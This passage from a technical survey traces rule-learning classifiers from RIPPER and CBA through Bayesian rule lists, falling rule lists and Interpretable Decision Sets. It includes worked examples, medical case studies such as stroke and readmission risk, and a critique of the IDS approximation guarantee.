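Speed was a separate obstacle. C4.5rules extracts rules from a decision tree and then simplifies them, and its running time on noisy data grew roughly as the cube of the number of examples. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, estimated that it would need 79 years of computing for one artificial problem with 500,000 examples. He improved the accuracy of IREP, a faster method that Fürnkranz and Widmer had published in 1994.

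For each new rule, IREP randomly splits the remaining examples into two thirds for growing the rule and one third for pruning it. It adds predicates until the rule covers no negative examples in the growing set. Because a rule grown this way usually fits some noise, IREP then tries the rule without its last predicate, without its last two and so on, and keeps the version that scores best on the pruning set.

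Cohen found that IREP's pruning score was at fault on some problems where more data didn't help. If a rule covers p positive and n negative pruning examples, IREP's score depends only on p − n. It therefore prefers a rule that covers 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives to one that covers 1,000 positives and a single negative. His own algorithm, RIPPER, uses

$$\frac{p-n}{p+n}$$

which gives these rules 0.33 and 0.998. (The formula is accuracy on a different scale, so 3 out of 3 again outscores 28 out of 30. Here the protection against luck comes from using fresh examples.)

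IREP also stopped too early. It ended at the first rule with an error rate above 50% on the pruning examples, and a rule that covers only a handful of them can fail that test by chance. RIPPER instead tracks description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rules plus the number needed to list the training examples they get wrong. In a simplified calculation, listing 50 mistakes among 1,000 examples takes about 286 bits, and listing 40 takes about 242. A rule with three predicates chosen from 40 takes about 9 bits under Cohen's scheme, so adding it reduces the total if it corrects ten mistakes, which saves 44 bits, but not if it corrects only one, which saves about 4. RIPPER adds rules until the total is more than 64 bits above the lowest so far, then goes back and deletes any rules that increase the total.

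RIPPER's last stage reconsiders each rule in light of all the others, which sequential covering never does. For each rule, it grows a replacement from scratch and makes a revision by adding predicates to the existing rule. It prunes both to minimise the error of the whole rule set, then keeps whichever of the original, replacement and revision gives the shortest total description. It then adds rules to cover any remaining positive examples. RIPPER2, the version Cohen tested most, runs this stage twice.

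On 37 benchmark problems, IREP had a lower error rate than C4.5rules on 11 and a higher one on 23. RIPPER2 had a lower error rate than C4.5rules on 21 and a higher one on 15, with one tie. RIPPER2's lead was not statistically significant, but it processed 500,000 examples in 61 minutes. The algorithm is still in use as *JRip* in Weka, a free machine learning toolkit. By default, JRip still reserves one third of the data for pruning and does two optimisation runs.

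### CBA and rule mining

All these learners except BruteDL search for a few rules and never evaluate most of the others. Association rule mining, which retailers had been using on shopping records, lists every rule that holds often enough. *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Hsu and Ma, 1998) introduced CBA, a method that builds a classifier from such a list.

Rule mining measures each rule by its support and confidence. Support is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule's conditions and have its label. Confidence is the share of the cases satisfying the conditions that also have the label, which is the rule's accuracy on the training data. If three cases out of ten satisfy the conditions and two of those three have the label, the support is 20% and the confidence is 67%. Liu and colleagues required a support of at least 1% and a confidence of at least 50%.

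Checking every conjunction would take too long, since 40 predicates can form 91,390 groups of four. The miner can skip many of them because adding a predicate to a rule never increases its support. If only eight patients in a thousand are smokers with a rare blood type and need a scan, adding conditions to that rule for "scan" cannot raise the count to ten. The miner first counts the examples that support each one-predicate rule and keeps the frequent rules. It combines these into two-predicate candidates, counts again, and continues with longer rules until no candidate is frequent. Even so, Bayardo (1997) found that miners designed for shopping baskets ran into a combinatorial explosion on classification data. Liu and colleagues capped the number of candidates at 80,000 and reached that limit on 16 of their 26 datasets.

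CBA turns the mined rules into a decision list as follows:

1. Sort the rules by confidence, break ties by support, and break any remaining ties in favour of the rule found earlier.
2. Go down the sorted rules. If a rule correctly classifies at least one remaining training case, add it to the list and delete all the cases it covers.
3. After each addition, count the training errors the list would make if it ended there with the most common remaining class as its default.
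4. Cut the list at the point where that count was lowest.

CBA calculates confidence on all the training data, so a rule's rank doesn't measure how accurate it is on the cases that reach it. This is Segal and Etzioni's overlap problem again. CBA evaluates the rules together only when it makes the final cut. Sorting by confidence again favors a rule that is right on 3 of 3 cases over one that is right on 28 of 30. In a dataset of 300 cases, the 3-case rule just meets the 1% minimum, so it goes first unless an optional pruning step removes it.

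CBA nevertheless did well on test data. Its average error over the 26 datasets was between 15.6% and 15.8%, depending on the settings, compared with 16.7% for C4.5rules. CBA had the lower error on 16 of the datasets. The miner produced an average of 35,140 rules per dataset, which pruning reduced to 2,377. The finished classifiers averaged 69 rules, and the largest had 386.

### What nobody measured

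Liu and colleagues say that the length of their classifiers "is not a problem", because the classifier only has to label future cases, and that people looking for insight can search the mined rules instead. They mention biologists who wanted to know how the colour of a sample related to the outcome of a drug screening. C4.5 found no rule about colour, but CBA's miner did. Such a rule is useful for understanding the data, but a rule picked from the thousands mined may play no part in the classifier's decisions, so it may tell the biologist nothing about the model.

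The other researchers wanted people to read the model itself and assumed that rules would make this possible. Clark and Niblett measured complexity by counting predicates, but acknowledged that judging it is partly subjective. Segal and Etzioni said that homogeneous lists are easier to understand and left the demonstration to future work. Cohen cited one source for the claim that rule sets are readable, and his own comparisons cover error rates and running times. None of them tested whether a reader, such as a doctor, could work out what a list would predict. Researchers have run such tests on rule models only since 2011, and they were still using CN2 and CBA as baselines for new methods in 2016.

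According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Michie defined machine learning in the 1980s by two measures of success, predictive accuracy and comprehensibility. Comprehensibility was harder to measure, and the definitions of the 1990s included only accuracy. A learner that gained a point of accuracy by producing a list several times as long would therefore show an improvement in its published results.

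## Bayesian rule lists, 2013 to 2017

In *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) gave every complete rule list a single score that rewards both fit and brevity, then searched among whole lists for high scores. CN2 and CBA, by contrast, choose rules for accuracy and keep a list short, if at all, by stopping early or cutting off the end. RIPPER uses description length to weigh accuracy against size, but still builds its rules one at a time and repairs them afterwards. Letham, Rudin and colleagues had published a shorter version of their work in 2013 as the Bayesian List Machine, with a different formula for brevity. They named the final method Bayesian Rule Lists, though some papers call it Bayesian Decision Lists.

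The rules in a Bayesian rule list give probabilities instead of just labels. A list learned from the Titanic's passenger records begins with the rule "if male and adult", which gives a 21% chance of survival. For the remaining women and children, the list gives 44% in third class, 96% in first class and 88% for the rest.

### Scoring a whole list

A Bayesian method gives each possible list a probability before it looks at the labels, the prior, and then revises that probability according to how well the list fits the data. The revised probability is the posterior. Letham and colleagues define the prior through a generative model, an imaginary procedure that could have produced the data:

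1. A rule miner lists every condition that is frequent enough and has no more than a set number of predicates. (A condition here is the whole "if" part of a rule.) This collection, 𝒜, stays fixed from then on.
2. Draw the number of rules, m, from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with parameter λ.
3. For each rule, draw the number of predicates, c, from another Poisson distribution with parameter η, leaving out zero and any size that 𝒜 cannot supply.
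4. Pick a condition of that size from 𝒜. Every unused one is equally likely.
5. For each rule and for the default, draw the probabilities of the labels from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameters are α.
6. For each patient, find the first rule that applies and draw a label with that rule's probabilities.

If d is the ordered list of conditions a₁ to aₘ, steps 2 to 4 give its prior:

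$$p(d\mid\mathcal{A},\lambda,\eta)=p(m\mid\mathcal{A},\lambda)\prod_{j=1}^{m}p(c_j\mid c_{<j},\mathcal{A},\eta)\,p(a_j\mid a_{<j},c_j,\mathcal{A})$$

The posterior is proportional to this prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels y if d were the true list:

$$p(d\mid x,y,\mathcal{A},\alpha,\lambda,\eta)\propto p(y\mid x,d,\alpha)\;p(d\mid\mathcal{A},\lambda,\eta)$$

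Nobody has to guess the label probabilities of step 5, because averaging over all their possible values leaves a formula that needs only counts. Let N_{j,l} be the number of training patients with label l for whom rule j is the first that applies, with j = 0 for the default. Then

$$p(y\mid x,d,\alpha)\propto\prod_{j=0}^{m}\frac{\prod_l\Gamma(N_{j,l}+\alpha_l)}{\Gamma\left(\sum_l(N_{j,l}+\alpha_l)\right)}$$

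where Γ(n) is (n − 1)! for whole numbers. With two labels and every α equal to 1, a rule that catches n₁ patients with one label and n₀ with the other contributes n₁! n₀! / (n₁ + n₀ + 1)!. Ten patients who all have the same label contribute 1/11, and ten who split five and five contribute 1/2,772, so the formula favours rules that separate the labels.

The user sets three hyperparameters. λ is roughly the list length the user expects before seeing the data, and η is roughly the expected number of predicates per rule. The αs act as counts of imaginary patients added to every rule, one count for each label. Letham and colleagues set every α to 1, which makes all risks between 0% and 100% equally likely in advance. The estimated risk for a rule is then (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₀ + 2), the same Laplace estimate that Clark and Boswell had added to CN2.

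### A choice between two lists

Suppose a clinic has records of 20 patients, half of them smokers, and knows which patients needed a lung scan. One candidate rule list uses only smoking status, and the other starts with a rule for smokers aged 50 or older.

| List | Rule | Needed a scan | Did not | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | if smoker | 8 | 2 | 1/495 |
| Short | else | 1 | 9 | 1/110 |
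| Long | if smoker and at least 50 | 5 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Long | else if smoker | 3 | 2 | 1/60 |
| Long | else | 1 | 9 | 1/110 |

Multiplying the contributions gives a likelihood of 1/54,450 for the short list and 1/39,600 for the long one. The long list's likelihood is about 1.4 times as high.

For the prior, let λ be 3 and η be 1, and suppose the miner found 10 conditions with one predicate and 40 with two. A rule then has one predicate with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. Leaving out a constant that both lists share, the priors are

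$$\text{short: }\frac{3^1}{1!}\times\left(\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{10}\right)=0.2$$

$$\text{long: }\frac{3^2}{2!}\times\left(\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{40}\right)\times\left(\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{10}\right)=0.0025$$

The prior favours the short list 80 to 1, and after allowing for the fit, the posterior still favours it about 58 to 1. The long list is less probable because its extra rule is one choice among 40, and the prior spreads its probability over all of them. λ doesn't penalise the long list here, because with λ at 3, two rules are more probable than one.

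With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the long list fits about 440,000 times better, which easily outweighs the prior's preference for the short one. The prior doesn't grow with the data, so strong enough evidence for another rule will always outweigh it. This is sensible statistics, but it means λ only sets a preferred length and doesn't stop the list from growing longer.

### From a cloud of lists to one

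Real problems have far too many lists to score them all. The stroke study described below had about 2,200 mined conditions, which make some 10²⁰ ordered lists of six rules. Letham and colleagues therefore used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a kind of random walk. The walk starts at a random list and repeatedly proposes one of three changes with equal probability: moving a rule to another position, adding a condition from 𝒜, or removing a rule. The sampler tends to accept a change that raises the posterior and may also accept one that lowers it, though less often the larger the drop. The exact acceptance probability also corrects for some changes being easier to propose than to reverse. In the long run the walk visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability. Because it can undo an early choice, it is less likely than a greedy learner to get stuck with a bad first rule.

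They ran three walks from different starting points, threw away the first half of each, and checked that the rest agreed.

This produces thousands of lists, but a doctor wants only one. The list with the highest posterior tends to be unusually short, because the probability for each length is divided among all the lists of that length. The 50 conditions in the example make 50 one-rule lists and 2,450 two-rule lists, so each two-rule list gets a much smaller share. Letham and colleagues therefore calculate the average length and the average number of predicates per rule across the sample. If the average length is 5.4, they consider only lists of five or six rules. They round the average number of predicates in the same way and take the most probable list that remains, which they call BRL-point. A second classifier, BRL-post, averages the predictions of all the sampled lists, but they concede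 that it is no longer interpretable.

On artificial data generated from known five-rule lists, the posterior concentrated on the true list as the number of observations grew from 100 to 5,000. On finished tic-tac-toe boards, BRL-point found the eight ways for X to win and had 100% accuracy, compared with 94% for C5.0 and 90% for CART, two greedy tree learners. This comparison slightly favors BRL-point because λ was set to 8, the number of winning lines, and η to 3, the number of squares in each line.

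### The stroke study

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors estimate the risk with scores that experts designed by hand. CHADS₂ gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. A later version, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, adds vascular disease, female sex and ages 65 to 74.

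Letham and colleagues used insurance claims from Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, to look for a replacement. They included all 12,586 patients who had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a full year of records before and after it. In the year after the diagnosis, 1,786 of them (14%) had a stroke. The predictors were sex, age bands and the presence or absence of 4,146 drugs and conditions in the patient's earlier records. They limited each rule to at most two predicates and set λ to 3 and η to 1.

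They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the patients into five parts and tests on each part a list learned from the other four. One of the five lists was this:

| Rule | Stroke risk | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| if hemiplegia (paralysis of one side) and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| else if cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| else if transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
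| else if blocked or narrowed carotid artery, no infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| else if altered state of consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| else if 70 or younger | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The credible interval contains the true risk with 95% probability, assuming the list itself is right. The first three rules mostly concern earlier strokes, in order of severity. The list has six rules plus a default because the data outweighed the prior, which favored shorter lists (λ = 3).

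Letham and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke than for a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Mean AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| BRL-point, a single list | 0.756 | 21 minutes |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | none |
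| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 | none |
| CART (decision tree) | 0.704 | 13 minutes |
| C5.0 (decision tree) | 0.704 | 3 minutes |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.767 | 3 seconds |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 5 hours |
| Random forest (500 trees) | 0.774 | 12 hours |
| BRL-post, many lists averaged | 0.775 | 21 minutes |

A list short enough to fit on an index card beat both medical scores and came within 0.02 of a forest of 500 trees. This is good evidence that using a readable model reduced accuracy only slightly on this problem. The lead over CHADS₂ was less certain in smaller groups. When Letham and colleagues trained separate models for the 4,218 men, BRL-point scored 0.738 and CHADS₂ 0.730, a gap much smaller than the variation between folds. The random forest scored 0.773.

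The comparison with the medical scores also favoured the list, because it was trained on the same kind of patients it was tested on. CHADS₂ was calibrated on 1,733 people in Medicare, a different programme. The list's dataset had about seven times as many patients. Letham and colleagues describe it as over 6,000 times larger because they multiply patients by predictors. Requiring a full year of records after the diagnosis may also have excluded people who died during that year, some of them perhaps from strokes.

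The list does not show what causes strokes or what would prevent them. Hemiplegia comes first because it is often the result of an earlier severe stroke, and treating the paralysis would not remove the risk. The percentages also reflect the care these patients received after their diagnosis, so a doctor can't use them to predict what would happen without treatment or with a different treatment. The claim that the list is "as interpretable as CHADS₂" is based on its length, and no doctors read the list as part of the study.

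The five lists shared many conditions but were not identical. Letham and colleagues expect this because many different lists can predict about equally well, and they consider it an advantage for users who want a choice. The variation also means that a condition missing from the printed list may still predict strokes.

### Lists in which the risk can only fall

The stroke list doesn't quite sort patients from highest risk to lowest, because the risk rises from 15.8% to 16.0% in the middle and from 4.6% to 8.7% at the end. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2014) made the rules follow that order, so that doctors could start at the top and stop when they had found enough high-risk patients.

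They build the constraint into the formula for risk. The default has odds K, and each rule multiplies the odds of the line below it by a factor γ that is never less than 1:

$$v_l=K\,\gamma_l\,\gamma_{l+1}\cdots\gamma_{L-1},\qquad \text{risk}_l=\frac{v_l}{1+v_l}$$

Here L is the number of rules, numbered from 0 at the top. If the default odds are 0.1 and the two factors above it are 2 and then 3, the odds going up the list are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, or risks of 9%, 17% and 38%. The risk cannot rise on the way down, whatever the factors are. The rest of the method resembles Bayesian Rule Lists, with conditions mined in advance and a Poisson prior on the list's length. Wang and Rudin search for the most probable list using simulated annealing, another random walk that sometimes accepts a worse list to avoid getting stuck.

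Their main test used records from a US hospital on 7,944 patients with no earlier readmissions. The aim was to predict who would be back within 30 days. From 33 features the method produced this list:

| Rule | Readmission risk | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| if bed sores and missed appointments | 33.3% | 770 |
| else if poor prognosis and maximum care | 28.4% | 278 |
| else if poor condition and missed appointments | 24.6% | 337 |
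| else if bed sores | 19.8% | 308 |
| else if negative ideation and missed appointments | 18.2% | 291 |
| else if maximum care | 13.8% | 477 |
| else if missed appointments | 6.0% | 1,127 |
| else if mood problems | 4.5% | 1,325 |
| else | 0.9% | 3,031 |

"Negative ideation" means suicidal or violent thoughts, and "maximum care" means the patient is confined to bed. The first three rules cover 17% of the patients and, by the table's figures, about 56% of the readmissions. A nurse with time for only a few follow-up calls could use just those three rules.

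The falling order also prevents mistakes from reading the rules out of order. When several rules apply to a patient, the first always has the highest risk, so a reader can check the rules in any order and take the largest number. But the group of patients that each number describes still depends on the rules above it. "Interpretable Decision Sets" addressed this problem in 2016.

In cross-validation on the hospital data, falling rule lists had a mean AUC of 0.80, against 0.82 for logistic regression, 0.79 for random forests and 0.52 for CART. The constraint lowered AUC more on spam detection, where the lists scored 0.91 while logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines all scored 0.97. Wang and Rudin had expected some loss and argue that whether it is worth accepting depends on the application.

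Chen (2017), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, replaced the Bayesian model with a direct optimisation and added a "softly" falling version that relaxes the constraint. According to the survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), another extension, causal falling rule lists, ranks groups by the estimated effect of a treatment, which the stroke list couldn't provide, instead of by risk.

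### A hundredfold speed-up

Whenever the sampler changes a list, it has to work out again which rule catches which patient. Yang, Rudin and Seltzer (2017), in *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists*, found that this step took up the vast majority of the running time, and they rebuilt it around bit vectors. Each condition gets a string of bits, one per patient, with 1 where the condition holds. Suppose that for eight patients the first condition is 11010000 and the second is 01011000. The second rule catches the patients with a 1 in its own string and a 0 in the first:

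$$01011000 \;\text{AND NOT}\; 11010000 = 00001000$$

That is one patient, the fifth. A processor can do such operations on many bits at once, and a million patients take up only 128 kilobytes per condition. Yang and colleagues also recalculate only the part of the list below a change, which roughly halves the running time. This, together with a move from Python to C, made the program more than 100 times faster than the original code on the same data.

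Yang and colleagues also proved two bounds that shrink the search. The first limits the length of the most probable list. With 10 features, λ at 3 and about 100 patients of each label, that list has at most about 36 rules. The second is an upper limit on the posterior of any list that starts with particular rules. If this limit is below the posterior of the best list found so far, the program can skip every list that starts with those rules. For example, in tic-tac-toe, no list whose first two rules each test only whether O holds a certain square can have a log posterior above −272.5, and the program had already found a list at −105.0. In practice they apply this check only to the first rule of each new starting list, but in some cases even that made the search ten times faster.

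The method took about 18 seconds on a laptop to predict who earned over $50,000 from census records on 45,121 people. CART took less than a second and a support vector machine took four minutes. On a million records with about 1,000 mined rules, the method took 45 minutes and reached an AUC of 0.940, while CART took 33 minutes and reached 0.886. On 50,000 records with 50,000 rules, the method took two and a half hours and reached an AUC of 0.925, while CART took 84 seconds and reached 0.906.

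One of the lists for the income data has 18 rules and a default. Data on 45,000 people provide enough evidence to justify many rules despite the prior, as in the example of the two lists. Yang and colleagues also used the length of a first trial list as λ for the main run, which further weakened the pressure toward short lists. The method's speed made it practical on large datasets, where it is also most likely to produce a list too long to remember.

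The faster program looks for the single most probable list instead of mapping the whole posterior, but it can't prove that it has found that list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues point out that earlier rule-list methods give no guarantee of how close a list is to the best possible one. Their own algorithm, CORELS, provides this guarantee.

### Tests on other patients

Wang and Rudin quote the director of the US National Institute of Justice, who said that an interpretable model in use is better than a more accurate one that sits unused. No published report seems to describe a clinic using the stroke list or the readmission list, or anyone testing either on patients from another source. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because hospitals don't publish reports on every tool they try.

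In *Explainable AI enables clinical trial patient selection to retrospectively improve treatment effects*, Mellem, Kollada and colleagues (2021) applied Bayesian rule lists to a finished schizophrenia trial to describe which patients gained more from the drug paliperidone than from a placebo. Among all 197 patients analysed, those on the drug ended 0.82 standard deviations better off than those on the placebo. Among the 87 whom the rule lists selected, the difference was 1.24. But the lists learned from labels produced by a regression model trained on all 197 patients, so the patients used to test a list had already influenced its labels. Mellem and colleagues did not test their final list on outside data.

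Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test in *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*. They trained a Bayesian rule list and several other models on data from children with torso injuries at 20 emergency departments, then tested the models on 2,188 children from a separate study in 14 departments. The models had to identify children who needed urgent treatment for an abdominal injury, so that the others could avoid a CT scan and its radiation. On children held back from the first dataset, the Bayesian list identified 90% of those who needed treatment and correctly cleared 58% of the rest. It did about as well in the second study, while a random forest and a CART tree lost much of their accuracy.

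The list therefore held up on new patients, although the test used old records and did not affect anyone's care. Kornblith and colleagues recommended a different model for a trial in practice, an instrument that emergency researchers had published in 2013. It clears fewer children, but it identified 94% of those who needed treatment among the children held back from the first dataset and 97% in the second study. This instrument is also a decision list, with seven checks in a fixed order, and the risk falls from each check to the next.

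## Interpretable decision sets, 2016

Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS) in 2016 for readers who want to know what a model has learned in general, for example about depression. A decision list is much less helpful for this than for classifying one patient, when the reader can start at the top and stop at the first rule that applies. Lakkaraju and colleagues call a rule model interpretable only if a person can look at the rules and tell which cases get each label, so their learner scores whole decision sets on accuracy and several measures of readability at once.

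### The case against lists

Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the "if" parts of the first three rules in a list. The third rule applies only to cases for which

$$\neg s_1 \land \neg s_2 \land s_3$$

is true, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The diabetes rule that inherits conditions from the lung cancer and depression rules is the third in its list. Each further rule can only collect cases that all the earlier ones left over, so the groups get narrower and harder to describe on the way down.

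The problem grows with the number of labels. If a list covers six diseases, most of them have to come after rules for other diseases, and a rare one may be predicted only when no rule applies. The Bayesian rule list that Lakkaraju and colleagues trained on their medical data had no rule for two rare blood cancers.

In a decision set, each rule has to be accurate by itself. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that decision sets can represent every function that lists and trees can, but they may need longer rules to do so. For example, a decision list can represent Kohavi and Benson's function using only short rules, while a decision set without conflicts needs at least one rule that tests every attribute.

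### Seven terms

IDS begins with rule mining, as CBA and Bayesian Rule Lists do. The miner supplies itemsets, which are conjunctions of predicates that hold for at least 1% of the data. IDS then pairs every itemset with every label, however inaccurate the result, so 100 itemsets and three labels make 300 candidate rules. To score a set of them, Lakkaraju and colleagues define four quantities on the training data:

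- cover(r) is the set of data points that satisfy the itemset of rule r, whatever their label.
- overlap(r, r′) is the set of points that lie in the covers of both r and r′.
- correct-cover(r) is the part of cover(r) whose label matches the rule's.
- incorrect-cover(r) is the rest of cover(r).

Suppose rule A, "if smoker and respiratory illness then scan", covers patients 1, 2 and 3, and rule B, "if smoker and at least 50 then scan", covers patients 3, 4, 5 and 6. Every patient except patient 2 needed a scan. A's correct cover is patients 1 and 3, its incorrect cover is patient 2, and B's cover is entirely correct. The two rules overlap on patient 3.

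The objective is the sum of seven terms. In the table, N is the number of data points, M is the number of itemsets, and L is the number of predicates in the longest itemset.

| Term | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | M − number of rules | few rules |
| f₂ | L × M − total number of predicates | short rules |
| f₃ | N × M² − total overlap of pairs with the same label | little redundancy |
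| f₄ | N × M² − total overlap of pairs with different labels | few conflicts |
| f₅ | number of labels that at least one rule predicts | a description of every class, even rare ones |
| f₆ | N × M − total incorrect cover | precision: rules that are seldom wrong |
| f₇ | number of points that at least one rule covers correctly | recall: few cases missed |

(The published sum for f₃ also counts each rule's overlap with itself. This looks like a slip, because a related measure later in the paper has the same kind of sum and only makes sense without the self-overlaps.)

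IDS looks for the set R that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{7}\lambda_i f_i(R)$$

where the weights λ are zero or more. Overlap gets two terms so that a user can penalise conflicts more heavily than harmless repetition.

### Diminishing returns and local search

With 300 candidates there are 2³⁰⁰ possible decision sets, and finding the best one is NP-hard. The search is easier to approximate because the objective is submodular, which means that a rule adds less to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If R is contained in T and rule e is in neither,

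$$f(R\cup\{e\})-f(R)\;\ge\;f(T\cup\{e\})-f(T)$$

In the clinic example, with every weight at 1, adding rule B to the empty set subtracts one point for the extra rule and two for its predicates. It adds one for describing the label "scan" and four for the patients it covers correctly, for a net gain of two. If rule A is already in the set, adding B still subtracts three points for length, plus one for the overlap. It adds nothing for the label and only three for new patients, for a net loss of one. Adding a rule can therefore lower the score, so the objective is also non-monotone.

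Lakkaraju and colleagues used smooth local search, an algorithm that Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák had published for functions of this kind. It keeps a working set A of candidate rules, but evaluates each change on random sets that resemble A instead of on A itself:

1. Start with A empty. Score a random half of the candidates to get a rough estimate of the maximum, called OPT.
2. Draw random sets that include each rule in A with probability 2/3 and each rule outside it with probability 1/3. For every candidate, estimate how much the average score changes when that rule is put in rather than left out.
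3. If some rule outside A raises the average by more than 2·OPT/n², where n is the number of candidates, add it to A and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, if some rule in A lowers the average by more than the same amount, remove it and return to step 2.
5. When no change qualifies, draw one last random set and return it.

The whole procedure runs twice, with a different last draw each time. In the first run, the last draw uses the same probabilities as step 2. In the second, it returns every candidate not in A. The better of the two results has an expected score of at least about 2/5 of the maximum.

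The last draw is odd for a method meant to produce short models. The first run keeps at least a third of the candidates on average, so 300 candidates give an average of 100 rules or more. The second run returns a short set only if A contains nearly all the candidates. Yet Lakkaraju and colleagues report a decision set for six diseases with only 12 rules. Their released code also contains a deterministic local search without the random draw. They may have used it to obtain such small sets, but their paper describes only the random version.

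### What the 2/5 guarantee is worth

The paper presents the guarantee as an advantage over greedy learners, which have none. The guarantee's value depends on how high a bad decision set scores. Suppose there are 1,000 data points, three labels, and 100 itemsets with at most three predicates each, and every weight is 1. The empty set, which has no rules, predicts the default label for every data point. It scores 100 on f₁, 300 on f₂, 10,000,000 each on f₃ and f₄, and 100,000 on f₆, for a total of 20,100,400. No set can score more than 20,101,403, because only f₅ and f₇ can rise above their values for the empty set, by at most 3 and 1,000.

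Everything useful the rules could do is worth at most 1,003 points, but the guarantee allows a shortfall of 12 million. At these weights, the guarantee doesn't rule out any set that uses each itemset at most once, because every such set scores at least 15,050,000, or 75% of the upper bound, even if every rule covers everybody and is wrong about all of them.

The theory behind the search requires an objective that is never negative, so Lakkaraju and colleagues subtract each penalty from a constant meant to exceed the penalty's largest possible value. Adding these constants to every score doesn't change which set is best, but it does change how good a set must be to reach two-fifths of the best score.

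Other weights could make the guarantee informative. With the rest at 1, the empty set could fall below two-fifths of the maximum only if the weight on f₇ exceeded 30,000, or about three million with 1,000 itemsets. Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted their weights to validation data, so their objective may have been less lopsided than the example. But when Antony, Sankaran and colleagues tested IDS in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026), they tried only weights from 1 to 500. In the example, with the weights on f₅ and f₇ at 500 and the others at 1, the empty set would still reach more than 97% of the maximum.

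Nobody seems to have published this objection, or a reply to it, though two papers come close. In *PyIDS*, Filip and Kliegr (2019) observe that the terms have different scales, which makes the weights hard to set by hand, and suggest normalising them. In *Diverse Rule Sets*, Zhang and Gionis (2020) describe the objective as non-normalised, meaning that the empty set does not score zero. They cite a randomised algorithm that guarantees half the maximum instead of two-fifths, but this is no more useful when the maximum is 20 million.

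Their own objective avoids the difficulty. It adds a quality score for each rule to a measure of how little each pair of rules overlaps, and both sums are zero for the empty set. A deterministic algorithm reaches at least half of the maximum, so the guarantee excludes the empty set whenever a good set exists. (It applies only to the candidate rules that the algorithm has sampled, not to all possible rules.)

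A second problem with the theorem is its false claim that the objective is never negative. The constants allow for at most one rule per itemset, but IDS may use an itemset once for each label. With one itemset and two labels, a set that contains both rules gives f₁ = 1 − 2 = −1, and the whole objective is negative if f₁ is the only term with a positive weight. Terms f₂, f₃, f₄ and f₆ can be negative for the same reason. Replacing the number of itemsets with the number of candidate rules, here 300, fixes this. But it also raises the empty set's score to 180,301,200 out of at most 180,302,203, so the repaired guarantee is even weaker.

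Neither problem means that IDS finds bad rules. They mean that the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Three datasets

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested IDS on decisions that people normally make:

- The bail data describe 86,152 defendants released by US state courts between 1990 and 2009. The model predicts whether a defendant will stay out of trouble, fail to appear in court, commit a non-violent crime or commit a violent one.
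- The student data describe 21,713 pupils in one school district, tracked through grades 6 to 8. The model predicts who will graduate on time, graduate late or drop out.
- The medical data describe 150,743 patients of an online health records company. The model predicts which of six diseases a patient has: asthma, diabetes, depression, lung cancer, leukaemia or myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer.

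"Interpretable Decision Sets" tuned the weights on a held-out 5% of the data, changing one weight at a time. It chose the weights that gave the highest AUC while keeping the model within limits such as at most 15 rules and at most 15% of cases uncovered. These limits, not the guarantee, kept the sets small. The table shows AUC from ten-fold cross-validation.

| Model | Bail | Students | Medical |
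|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.612 |
| Bayesian rule list | 0.672 | 0.725 | 0.592 |
| CBA | 0.707 | 0.760 | 0.630 |
| CN2 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.648 |
| Decision tree | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| Gradient boosting, 50 trees | 0.712 | 0.772 | 0.642 |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 0.709 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Logistic regression | 0.664 | 0.738 | 0.600 |

CN2, CBA and a decision tree all score above IDS on all three datasets, although the abstract describes decision sets as being as accurate as state-of-the-art methods. In the paper's tests, the gaps are small and not statistically significant on the bail and student data, but they are significant on the medical data. CN2, a learner from 1989, has the best score of any model on the medical data, and IDS's margin over guessing is only about three-quarters of CN2's. IDS beats the Bayesian rule list, the only competitor built to be concise,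 on all three datasets.

In an ablation, Lakkaraju and colleagues removed parts of the objective and retrained the model. Without the two terms for brevity, AUC on the medical data rose from 0.612 to 0.636, close to the random forest's, while the average rule grew from 3.2 predicates to 6.9. Removing the terms that penalise overlap left AUC almost unchanged, at 0.610. Removing f₅ produced a set with no rule for myelofibrosis.

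### Measuring readability

For the medical data, the paper also compares the rule models on five measures of readability:

| Model | Overlap | Uncovered | Predicates per rule | Rules | Classes described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.09 | 0.13 | 3.17 | 12 | all 6 |
| Bayesian rule list | 0 | 0.18 | 8.46 | 11 | 4 of 6 |
| CBA | 0 | 0.14 | 8.60 | 32 | all 6 |
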